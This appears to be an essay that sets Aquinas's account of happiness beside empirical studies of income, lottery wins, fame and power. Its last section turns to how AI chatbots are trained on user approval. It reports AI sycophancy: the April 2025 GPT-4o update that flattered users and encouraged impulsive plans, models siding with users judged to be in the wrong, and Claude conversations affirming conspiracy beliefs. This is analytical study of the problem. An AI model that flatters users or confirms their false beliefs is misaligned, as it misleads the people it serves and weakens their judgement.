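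The word "disfigures" is a problem for Rawls too, because it implies that a self has a proper shape. For Rawls, a person is happy when his rational plan of life is going well and he is confident that it will continue to. Earlier in the book he imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepts that counting grass is this man's good. A Thomist can say that the man is wasting abilities that human nature gives people. Rawls can call him odd, but it is hard to see how Rawls could call him disfigured if the plan suits his desires and abilities.

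Finnis and Grisez avoid Rawls's objection in another way, by making the last end inclusive. Finnis identifies it with "integral human fulfilment", a combination of many goods. He thinks nobody can achieve this in the present life, where it serves only as an ideal, and that only faith gives reason to expect it after death.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that could give a person any experiences she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

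The experience machine appears to support article 6. If happiness were delight, a person in the machine would lack nothing, but most readers feel that she lacks a great deal. Stenberg mentions that people sometimes say they once thought they were happy but now know that they weren't. They need not mean that they were wrong about how they felt. Someone who left the machine might well say the same.

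De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, questioned whether people refuse because they value reality. They may instead prefer to keep the life they have, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias. De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's description, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

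De Brigard put the question to 72 American undergraduates, who heard different things about the real life waiting for them.

| What the students learned about their real life | Share who would stay in the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared about reality as much as Nozick supposed, far more of them should have wanted to leave. But the sample was small. If the three groups were equal, each had 24 students, so 46% and 50% differ by only one student, and each figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

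The results do not favour hedonism either. A thorough hedonist would presumably prefer a millionaire's life in Monaco to an ordinary student's, yet half of that group would have stayed. Some may have been thinking of the family and friends they would leave behind. A student who stays for her mother's sake cares about something besides her own pleasure, even if her mother is part of the program.

The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking people about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it, so that neither alone was the life he was used to. The share who favoured the machine was 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original story. The share was 16 points higher when people chose for themselves in a version with fewer distractions, such as doubts about whether the machine would work.

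In a more recent chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may refuse to plug in because they dislike risk. He also points to the online world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. But Second Life is a poor comparison because its users are often talking to other people. They may become friends, and Aquinas could count that friendship as a real good.

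These experiments seriously weaken the claim that nearly everyone prefers reality to delight. They do less damage to article 6, where Aquinas argues from what delight depends on, not from what most people would choose. He did not accept majority opinion about money, so he would not treat the answers of 72 undergraduates as decisive about pleasure. But a Thomist who ignores the students who would stay in the machine cannot then cite the people who refuse to enter it. He can use Nozick's story to illustrate delight without a real good, but the story gives a hedonist little reason to change his mind.

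The example of the mathematician with a hidden mistake in her proof avoids some of these problems. She does not have to leave her life or trust a machine, so neither status quo bias nor fear of risk would easily explain a preference for the correct proof.

### Grisez and the goods of the kingdom

Aquinas says in article 8 that only God can satisfy the human will. Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher, first criticised this view at length in *Natural Law, God, Religion, and Human Fulfillment*, a 2001 paper that drew several replies. In his 2008 article he argues that the true last end is God's kingdom, a community of God, human beings and any other created persons. Its human members will see God and will also enjoy every other basic human good. His list includes life and health, knowledge and the experience of beauty, skilful work and play, marriage and parenthood, and harmony with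 God, with other people and within oneself.

Grisez's list of basic human goods does not include wealth, honour, fame, power or pleasure, so he can keep most of what Aquinas says about them while rejecting article 8. He differs from Aquinas on health, which Aquinas treats as serving the goods of the soul and Grisez considers a basic part of human fulfilment.

Several of Grisez's arguments depend on Catholic teaching. For example, Catholics ask the saints to pray for them, and nobody can sincerely pray for something without wanting it. So the saints still want things, although they already see God. Another argument depends less on Catholic teaching. Aquinas says that bodies and friends are not essential to perfect happiness but make it better. Grisez objects that nothing can improve what is already perfect.

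Aquinas can reply that the saints' possession of God improves while the good they possess stays the same. This removes the contradiction, but it explains the desire for a body better than the desire for friends. A saint might want her body back in order to enjoy God more fully, but if she longs to see her brother, she presumably wants his company for its own sake. Grisez seems right that the company of other people is a good distinct from the vision of God.

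Finnis tries to keep both views. When Aquinas says that God is the whole good of human beings, Finnis takes him to mean that God is enough for us to love and causes every other good. But God chose to create other things worth loving, including other people, so in another sense God is not our whole good. The position is attractive, but it requires reading a good deal into Aquinas's word "alone".

### A small lie

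Grisez and his critics have mostly disagreed about whether a person can have two last ends at once. In 2001 he gave four examples of people who seem to, including a politician who lives for both power and sex. He later accepted that Aquinas could explain three of them, for instance by treating power and sex together as the politician's single last end. Grisez still thinks that Aquinas cannot explain the fourth, a person who loves God but commits a minor sin.

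In the later article Grisez illustrates this with Miriam, who knows her sister's secret and lies when their mother asks about it. Miriam thinks the lie will displease God but is only a small sin. According to Aquinas, a small sin does not stop God from being her last end, and everything she does is for her last end. But she can hardly be lying for God's sake when she believes that God dislikes it. Grisez concludes that she has a second last end in telling this lie, her good relationship with her sister.

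Grisez reports replies to his earlier paper. MacDonald (2001), in *Aquinas's Ultimate Ends*, says that Grisez's examples are beside the point because the one end everybody has is something general, such as living well. W. H. Marshner distinguishes the set of goods a person hopes to have from the arrangement by which she hopes to get them, such as getting rich or getting to heaven, and says that she can have only one such set at a time but can try several arrangements. Grisez answers that this is not Aquinas's distinction, since a miser wants both money and the possession of it in a single act. Di Blasi (2001), in *Ultimate End, Human Freedom, and Beatitude*, says that someone who commits a small sin looks for happiness in a disordered way but never stops thinking of God as her last end. Grisez objects that this assumes what he was trying to disprove.

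MacDonald's earlier article suggests a better reply, that Miriam is not fully rational when she lies, because she wants to live for God and does something she knows conflicts with that aim. But in article 6 of question 1 Aquinas says that people want whatever they want for the sake of the last end, and he does not restrict this to people who are thinking clearly. The reply therefore supports only the weaker claim that people do so when they are fully rational.

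The Dominican Ezra Sullivan (2010) published another reply to Grisez, *Seek First the Kingdom*. The two sides still differ over whether human fulfilment can be complete. Grisez thinks the blessed will go on wanting new things, acting and becoming happier for ever. Hobbes also described desire as unending, in his account of life on earth, but in Grisez's heaven nobody has to fear losing what they have.

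### How commentators now read question 2

Budziszewski's *Commentary on Thomas Aquinas's Treatise on Happiness and Ultimate Purpose* (2020) goes through the text article by article and keeps to the traditional reading, on which question 2 is a search for complete happiness that eliminates one candidate after another. Budziszewski attributes the temptation of wealth to sensuality as well as to the fears and ambitions that go with it, and notes that the Latin word *luxuria* can mean either luxury or lust. On his account, someone who wants to be rich imagines that he will be happy if he gets everything he wants. People often want wealth, then, because they already want the things Aquinas discusses in later articles, such as other people's admiration, power and pleasure.

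*Treatise on Beatitude* also takes the traditional view, and says explicitly that Aquinas means to exclude every set of finite goods as well as each good alone. It adds in its notes that complete happiness consists in being a saint, not a philosopher as the Greeks thought, because those who love God more will see God more perfectly.

In the main alternative, defended most recently in 2025, Stenberg argues that enjoyment is part of every kind of happiness. His account of happiness in this life is also more generous than that of readers who put contemplation first. He thinks that the work of a nurse, a plumber or a landscaper can contribute to imperfect happiness if it is genuinely good and the person enjoys it. On this reading of question 2, a plumber should not expect happiness from his fees or reputation, but he may find some in his work.

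## What research since the 1970s shows about money, status, fame and power

Higher fees might make Stenberg's plumber more satisfied with his life, even though he should not expect happiness from them. Economists and psychologists have studied questions like this since the 1970s, mostly by asking people how they feel and comparing their answers with their incomes.

### What surveys can test

Researchers ask some questions about life as a whole. The polling company Gallup, for example, asks people to imagine a ladder on which 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 the best, and to say which step they are on. Other questions are about mood, such as whether a person felt happy or worried yesterday. Researchers often call both "happiness", but it is clearer to call the first life satisfaction and the second mood.

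Neither is happiness in Aquinas's sense. Dr Hale, who got a medal for selling a useless tonic, could honestly put himself on the top step. So no survey can settle whether happiness consists in wealth or fame. But Aquinas also relies on factual claims. In article 1 he says that the desire for money is unlimited, and that people who get riches find them insufficient and want something else. These are generalisations, so data can count against them. In article 4 he says that people can have external goods and still be wicked, or lack other goods they need. Statistics matter little to this claim, because one example for each good is enough to support it.

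### Income, satisfaction and mood

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses that Gallup collected from Americans in 2008 and 2009. Their paper, *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), reported that people with higher incomes rated their lives more highly, with no sign of levelling off even above $120,000 a year. Mood improved with income only up to about $75,000. People in households with more than $120,000 reported smiling, worry and sadness about as often as those with $90,000 to $120,000.

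Poverty also seemed to make other troubles worse. Among people with incomes of at least $3,000 a month, 19% of those without a headache and 38% of those with one reported sadness or worry, a difference of 19 percentage points. Among people with incomes below $1,000 a month, the figures were 38% and 70%, a difference of 32 points.

Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average mood did not level off at the well-known figure of $75,000. He contacted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day for several weeks, and asked how they felt at that moment, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average mood rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it, so every doubling of income went with the same improvement. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 went with the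 same improvement as going from $25,000 to $50,000, though the increase in income is four times as large.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers helping to settle their disagreement. They concluded in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) that each had been partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, mood improved with income up to about $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among everyone else it kept improving, and among the happiest it improved faster above $100,000 than below.

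They think Kahneman and Deaton missed this because they used yes-or-no questions. Most people with good incomes said they had been happy the day before, so the answers could not separate the fairly happy from the very happy. The three researchers compare these questions to a dementia test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can detect illness but not differences among healthy people.

They also suggest that some miseries, such as bereavement, heartbreak and depression, remain however much a person earns. They did not measure this, but it fits Aquinas's argument that wealth cannot be happiness because a wealthy person can still lack other goods, as a rich widow lacks her husband.

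The connection between income and mood is weak. Killingsworth and colleagues give a correlation of 0.09, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variance in people's average mood. The typical person with $250,000 a year scored about five points higher on a 100-point scale than the typical person with $15,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness*, a study of income and daily mood, cites several earlier analyses of American and German surveys that found no connection between the two.

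These results also do not show that money improves anyone's mood. Cheerful people may more easily get well-paid jobs, and good health may help with both mood and earnings. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, object that the joint analysis did not account for such factors. They also point out that the least happy people on $50,000 and on $200,000 are different people. A large pay rise might end a man's misery if debt caused it but not if divorce did, and the results do not show what would happen in either case.

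These findings count a little against Aquinas's claim that people come to despise riches once they have them. If that usually happened, we would expect the rich to be less satisfied with their lives than people still hoping to become rich, and they are not. But the surveys do not refute him, because a person can be satisfied with her life and still find that money is not enough.

### Lottery winners

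Studying people who get money by chance is a better way to find out how it affects them. In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with players of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets but not won a large prize. In the others, they compared winners of large prizes with winners of small ones under the same rules. Because the groups differed only by luck, differences in their answers are good evidence of the money's effects.

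The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw the answers, and the invitation letter did not mention lotteries. The table gives the estimated effect of winning $100,000 after tax. The last column converts the estimates into points on each scale.

| What they measured | Effect in standard deviations | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 6 |
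| Satisfaction with life | 0.037 | 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| How happy people said they were | 0.016 | 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.07 on a scale from 12 to 48 |

The effects on satisfaction with finances and with life are statistically significant, but the other two are too small to distinguish from zero. If the effect is proportional to the prize, winning $500,000 raises life satisfaction by a little over a third of a point out of 10.

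The researchers also treated each prize as a yearly income and compared its effect with the usual difference in well-being between people with higher and lower incomes. The two were similar for life satisfaction, but the prize's effect on reported happiness and mental health was only about a third as large. Most of the ordinary connection between income and mood may therefore have some other cause, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

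These results count against Aquinas's claim that people despise riches once they have them. Lottery winners were still more satisfied with their finances years later, and the effect on life satisfaction did not fade over the period of the study. Some of that effect may have worn off in the first five years after the win, before the survey, but not all of it. According to earlier research that Lindqvist and colleagues cite, winners spent the money slowly, invested much of it cautiously and worked slightly less, contrary to the popular story that they waste it.

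But the results support the weaker claim that money does not supply the other goods a person needs. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to have come from satisfaction with finances. When the researchers controlled for this, the effect on life satisfaction fell by 73%. They also asked about health, friends, relatives, home, neighbourhood, spare time and society, and could rule out an effect on any of these as large as the effect on finances. There was weak evidence that winners enjoyed their spare time more.

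### When everybody gets richer

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people were more satisfied than poorer people, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily more satisfied as the country grew richer. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026), who worked with Easterlin, defends a version that covers many countries and applies only to long-term trends. Nigeria's national income, for example, more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. By the largest estimate he and Easterlin obtained, from data on up to 123 countries, an extra percentage point of annual economic growth would take about a century to raise average life satisfaction by one point.

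Easterlin's main explanation is that people judge their lives by a rising standard, because they get used to what they have and compare themselves with others. Suppose a carpenter earns €30,000 a year, like everyone else in his street, and judges his income only by his neighbours'. He will be more satisfied if his income rises to €45,000 while theirs stay the same, but not if everyone's rises to €45,000.

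Comparison with others could also explain why lottery winners stay satisfied while people in growing economies do not. A winner becomes richer than the neighbours, but economic growth mostly makes the neighbours richer too.

If Easterlin is right, riches fail to satisfy for a different reason from the one Aquinas gives. Aquinas thinks people see how little their possessions are worth as they come to know them better. On Easterlin's account, people may be no wiser about money but expect more of it. This is closer to Hobbes's view that people need more because others have more.

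Other economists dispute the paradox. *Subjective well‐being and income* (2013) compares rich and poor people, both between and within countries, and finds no income above which money stops mattering. That finding is compatible with the paradox's claim about trends over time. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, tested that claim with Gallup data from over 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. In poor countries, life satisfaction rose with economic growth, even after they allowed for changes in things such as health, freedom and support from other people. In rich countries, they found no significant link. Results for middle-income countries were mixed.

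Oparina and colleagues admit that eleven years is a short time for this purpose. O'Connor thinks that studies of yearly changes mainly pick up recessions and recoveries, when life satisfaction does fall and rise with national income. He and Easterlin studied longer trends and found that growth made no significant difference in poorer countries either. But they treated 13 formerly communist countries separately, because those countries' records begin after the collapse and cover only the recovery. Oparina and colleagues note that the link between growth and life satisfaction is stronger when those countries are included, so the dispute depends partly on whether to count them.

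Some of the disagreement may also come from the survey questions. O'Connor mentions research suggesting that the ladder question makes people think about wealth and power, so their answers may reflect their rank more than their satisfaction. Mood may also not be the exception it once seemed. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, a study of 33 European countries that used more detailed questions about mood, found that mood improved as national income rose over time, but it does not claim that growth was the cause.

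The finding that growth matters most in poor countries seems to fit Aquinas's view that people need only a certain amount of food, clothing and shelter. If he was right, more money should matter most to those who do not yet have enough. But when Oparina and colleagues compared individuals, they found that doubling a person's income went with a similar gain in rich and poor countries, about 0.3 points on the ladder. Natural needs cannot explain why a well-fed German with a higher income than her neighbour still tends to report a better life, though her higher rank might.

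### How much people say they want

Aquinas's claim that the desire for money is unlimited is easier to test, because researchers can ask people how much they want. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would need for it. The options ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough to make someone the richest person in the world at the time.

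Fewer than a quarter of respondents chose $100 billion. According to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*, most people in 86% of the countries thought $10 million or less would be enough for their whole lives, and in some countries the typical answer was as low as $1 million. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* adds that few people in China had unlimited wants, although the researchers had expected more in a culture like China's.

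The study is strong evidence against the view that everyone wants as much money as possible, but weaker evidence against Aquinas's narrower claim in question 30, which is only about people who make riches their end. The researchers asked people to think of an ideal life and then work out what it would cost, which encouraged them to treat money as a means. The quarter or so who chose the largest sum may be the people Aquinas had in mind.

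The answers were also guesses about a hypothetical future. A woman with €20,000 in the bank may believe that €1 million would be enough, then change her mind when she has it. To find out whether that happens, researchers have to look at what people want as they become richer.

Easterlin used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. Respondents saw a list of ten goods, including a holiday home, a second car and foreign travel, and said which they had and which they wanted. He concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

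In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain objects that Easterlin used selected parts of the data, and sometimes used education in place of income even though people had reported their incomes. He and Renata Bongiorno analysed the full survey of 11,865 people for *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, a paper that no journal had accepted when he wrote. They found that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and a substantial share had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money, although this share grew between the 1970s and the 1990s.

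Using everyone's answers is an improvement, but the list is too short to show that anybody has stopped wanting things. Someone who already has nine of the ten goods can report at most one unfulfilled want, even if she also wants something that isn't listed, such as a yacht. Bain accepts this problem but replies that the questions about wanting a lot of money don't depend on the list. That is true, but people may deny wanting a lot of money because it sounds greedy, or because they take "a lot" to mean much more than they have.

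Overall, the evidence goes against the broad claim in article 1 but is compatible with the narrower one in question 30. Nobody has yet followed a large group of people long enough to learn how many of those who name a limit would stop when they reached it.

### Making money the goal

Psychologists have also studied people who put money first, whether or not they have much of it. Helga Dittmar and colleagues (2014), in *The Relationship Between Materialism and Personal Well-Being*, combined 753 results from 259 samples. People who cared more about money and possessions tended to report lower well-being on a wide range of measures. The average correlation was modest, about −0.15, but its direction was consistent. This correlation does not show that loving money makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may also look to possessions for comfort.

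For *The Path Taken* (2009), Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci surveyed 147 recent American graduates twice, a year apart, to see what happens when people achieve such goals. Some of their goals were things like close friendships, personal growth and helping their communities, and others were money, fame and an attractive image. Graduates who thought a goal important tended to make progress towards it, whichever sort it was. Progress towards friendship or personal growth went with better psychological health. Progress towards money, fame or image did not, and went with more signs of distress.

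Of these studies, this one comes closest to Aquinas's remark about disappointment, and it supports him. But it is small and covers only people at the start of their careers. A young, highly paid lawyer in her second year may be anxious because she works 70 hours a week, and might feel better at age 40 if she kept the money and worked less.

The findings about the graduates seem to contradict those about the Swedish lottery winners, who were glad of their money for years. This is probably because the winners gave up nothing for it except the price of a ticket. If that is right, the money itself harms people less than what they neglect while chasing it. That would be a reason not to make money one's main goal, but not a reason to think that people who have money will despise it. Boethius made a similar complaint when he said that the pursuit of glory destroys a person's peace of mind.

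### Respect and power

In *The Local-Ladder Effect*, Cameron Anderson and colleagues (2012) reported four studies in which the respect people got in groups they belonged to, such as a club or a circle of colleagues, predicted their well-being better than their income and education did. One study followed business students until after they had graduated and joined new groups. Their satisfaction tended to rise or fall as they gained or lost respect.

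This supports the philosophers who think recognition matters, and Aristotle's remark that people want honour from those who know them. It is also evidence that honour does something for the person who receives it, which Aquinas does not deny. He argues that honour is a sign of some excellence the person already has, and the studies do not test that argument. Their measures would not distinguish Dr Marsh's satisfaction with her medal from Dr Hale's satisfaction with his.

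The evidence fits Boethius's picture of the frightened ruler less well. In *The Good Life of the Powerful*, Yona Kifer and colleagues (2013) asked more than 350 people how much power they felt they had. Those who felt most powerful were about 16% more satisfied with their lives than those who felt least powerful, and the difference was larger at work than among friends. Cheerful people may rate both their power and their lives highly, which could explain the difference. But in further experiments, making people feel powerful also made them feel truer to themselves, which in turn raised their reported well-being.

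Few of these people commanded soldiers, and none had to fear being killed for their power. The researchers mostly used "power" to mean influence in ordinary relationships, such as being able to get a colleague to listen. Aquinas says that people naturally avoid servitude, so he would not be surprised that they like having this influence. The results do not affect his main argument in article 4, that people can use power for good or for evil, because a bully who enjoys his influence over a frightened office would also raise the average satisfaction of the powerful.

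### Fame

Famous people are hard to study because there are few of them and they guard their privacy. Donna Rockwell and David Giles (2009) interviewed 15 well-known Americans for *Being a Celebrity*. The celebrities enjoyed the attention and the opportunities it brought, and some liked the thought that people would remember them after they died. But they also described losing their privacy, feeling isolated, and not knowing whether people liked them or their fame. Many went through a period of something like addiction to fame, and were unwilling to give it up despite their complaints.

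The interviewees' complaints fit Aquinas's claim that external goods can harm the people who have them, and their reluctance to give up fame fits the craving he describes in people who treat such goods as an end. But a sample of 15 people who agreed to talk cannot show how common either experience is.

A more systematic study, *The Price of Fame?* by Johanna Hepp and colleagues (2025), matched 324 famous singers with 324 less famous singers of the same sex, nationality and musical style and about the same age. The famous singers were about a third more likely to die at any given age, and died at about 75 on average, compared with 79 for the others. Because both groups were professional singers, late nights and touring are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Personality could still explain it, if the ambitious people who become stars also tend to take more risks.

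Even if fame does shorten lives, someone who dies early may still have had a happy life, and a singer might think fame worth losing four years. Aquinas would say that fame could not make her happy however long she lived, but he would have to rely on the argument of article 3 rather than the death rates.

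## User satisfaction as a training signal and measure in AI systems

Researchers who study money and fame usually ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. Companies that make AI chatbots measure a narrower kind of satisfaction by asking users whether they liked an answer. They use this feedback to compare versions of a chatbot and to train it to produce more of what people approve of.

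### From ratings to training

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue a piece of writing. This training alone does not make it good at answering questions, so developers train it further. One common method incorporates people's approval in three steps.

1. People read two answers to the same message and say which is better.
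2. Developers train a second program, called a reward model or preference model, to predict these judgements. It gives every answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The developers then adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Suppose a man writes that he missed his sister's wedding to watch a football match, and asks whether he was wrong. One answer says he did what was right for him, and the other says he should apologise. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores of the first and second answers. If 73 out of 100 people prefer the comforting answer, training the reward model gives that answer a score about one point higher. Training the AI system on these scores then makes comforting answers more likely, even in conversations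 that no rater has seen. The same procedure makes honest answers more likely if most raters prefer them. Nobody checks in either case whether the man made peace with his sister.

Developers also train AI systems on signals other than user satisfaction. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also rewards answers for being correct, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, says that developers now often use examples generated from such rules, but that human feedback still plays a central part. It adds that most of this feedback records people's short-term preferences, which may not match their long-term interests.

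In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that the preferences developers train on need not match what makes a human life go well. They propose that developers aim directly at a good life, while leaving users to decide what that means for them. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind and others at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the proposal is their own and does not commit their employers to anything.

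### Usage figures and surveys of users' lives

Companies also measure approval without training on it. OpenAI lets a small number of users try a new version before releasing it, and looks at how often they click thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two answers they choose, and how they use the product. Usage is the hardest of these to interpret. Someone who gets her tax form right in five minutes may not come back for a year, while someone who gets a bad answer may spend an hour trying to correct it.

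None of these figures shows how users' lives are going, so researchers have to ask the users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness separately from emotional dependence on the chatbot and from problematic use. A person can depend on a chatbot without being lonely, or be lonely and hardly use one. The researchers note that the effects can also vary with a user's personality, reasons for using a chatbot, and contact with other people. An average could therefore hide the fact that a sociable user benefits while an isolated one gets worse.

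### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says these clicks are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures, so outsiders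 cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision. OpenAI had used the same kind of approval to train and check the update, so the check was unlikely to reveal that users were enjoying flattery.

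OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users like it. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could help when people come to regret an answer, but not when they never find out that it misled them.

### Flattering advice

The GPT-4o episode shows that users can like a flattering chatbot, but not whether it harms them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first tested 11 models on requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than human advisers did. They also used 2,000 online forum posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models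 sided with them 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each remembered a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable. The table compares the two groups' answers.

| What participants rated | Difference in the group whose chatbot took their side |
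|---|---|
| How far they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger in these experiments, and about as large when the researchers said that a human wrote the reply. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

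These results show that people can prefer an adviser that makes them less willing to apologise, but not that the flattered group ended up worse off. Cheng and colleagues asked about people's intentions straight after the conversation and did not find out what happened to the relationships. Some participants in the live chats may also have been in the right and had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues explain that they did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Without one, part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic.

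### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who used a Claude model to sort 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 without reading them themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. In some, Claude agreed that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against the user. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

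Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all use. This difference makes sense, because a user can run code to see whether it works but has no such test for whether her husband is a narcissist.

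To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Approval was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words and showed signs of regret, but it was still above average where users had visibly come to believe something false and so, in Aquinas's terms, were delighted with an apparent good.

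The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. A frightened man might click thumbs up because Claude was kind to him, not because it agreed that his neighbours were spying on him. Nobody knows how he would have rated a kind answer that also told him the truth.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers had the same preferences as users. They wrote 360 messages likely to draw out risky answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. These were risky about as often as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore did not favour risky answers as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably avoid them.

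### Liking, wanting and well-being

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler can keep wanting to play long after he stops enjoying it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured both liking and wanting, along with people's psychological health.

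Researchers asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very warm, by altering the internal workings of a single model, Llama-3.1-70B. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user. The researchers also chose at random whether each person would discuss personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot would remember earlier conversations.

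The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones. Most measures run from 0 to 100, but the two health measures are in standard deviations.

| What they measured | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 points higher |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Mood after a conversation | 2.5 points higher |
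| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after a month | No difference (0.00) |
| Social health after a month | No clear difference (0.04 higher) |

The pleasure also faded. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, partly because they had grown to like the cold ones more. A developer who asked for ratings after one conversation would therefore overestimate how much people would keep enjoying a warm chatbot. People's sadness at the end of conversations grew over the month. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimated that one extra person would follow this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

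People liked the moderately warm versions best and became most attached to them, while the warmest version put some people off.

A month with a warm chatbot briefly improved people's mood, but it did not make the average person healthier or less healthy than a month with a cold one. Kirk and colleagues could rule out a difference in emotional health larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation in either direction, which is evidence against claims of large benefits or harms. A month may be too short for larger effects to appear, and we can learn little from an average about people who are already in crisis.

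People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the politics group was better off by about 0.09 standard deviations and the personal group was about the same. This suggests that talking about personal matters did no harm, but that people might have benefited more from talking about politics. That benefit is uncertain because the comparison with the single conversation was not randomised. People found the personal conversations more engaging at first, so choosing a subject by their early ratings would have favoured the one with the slightly worse outcome.

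### Friends, family and repeated use

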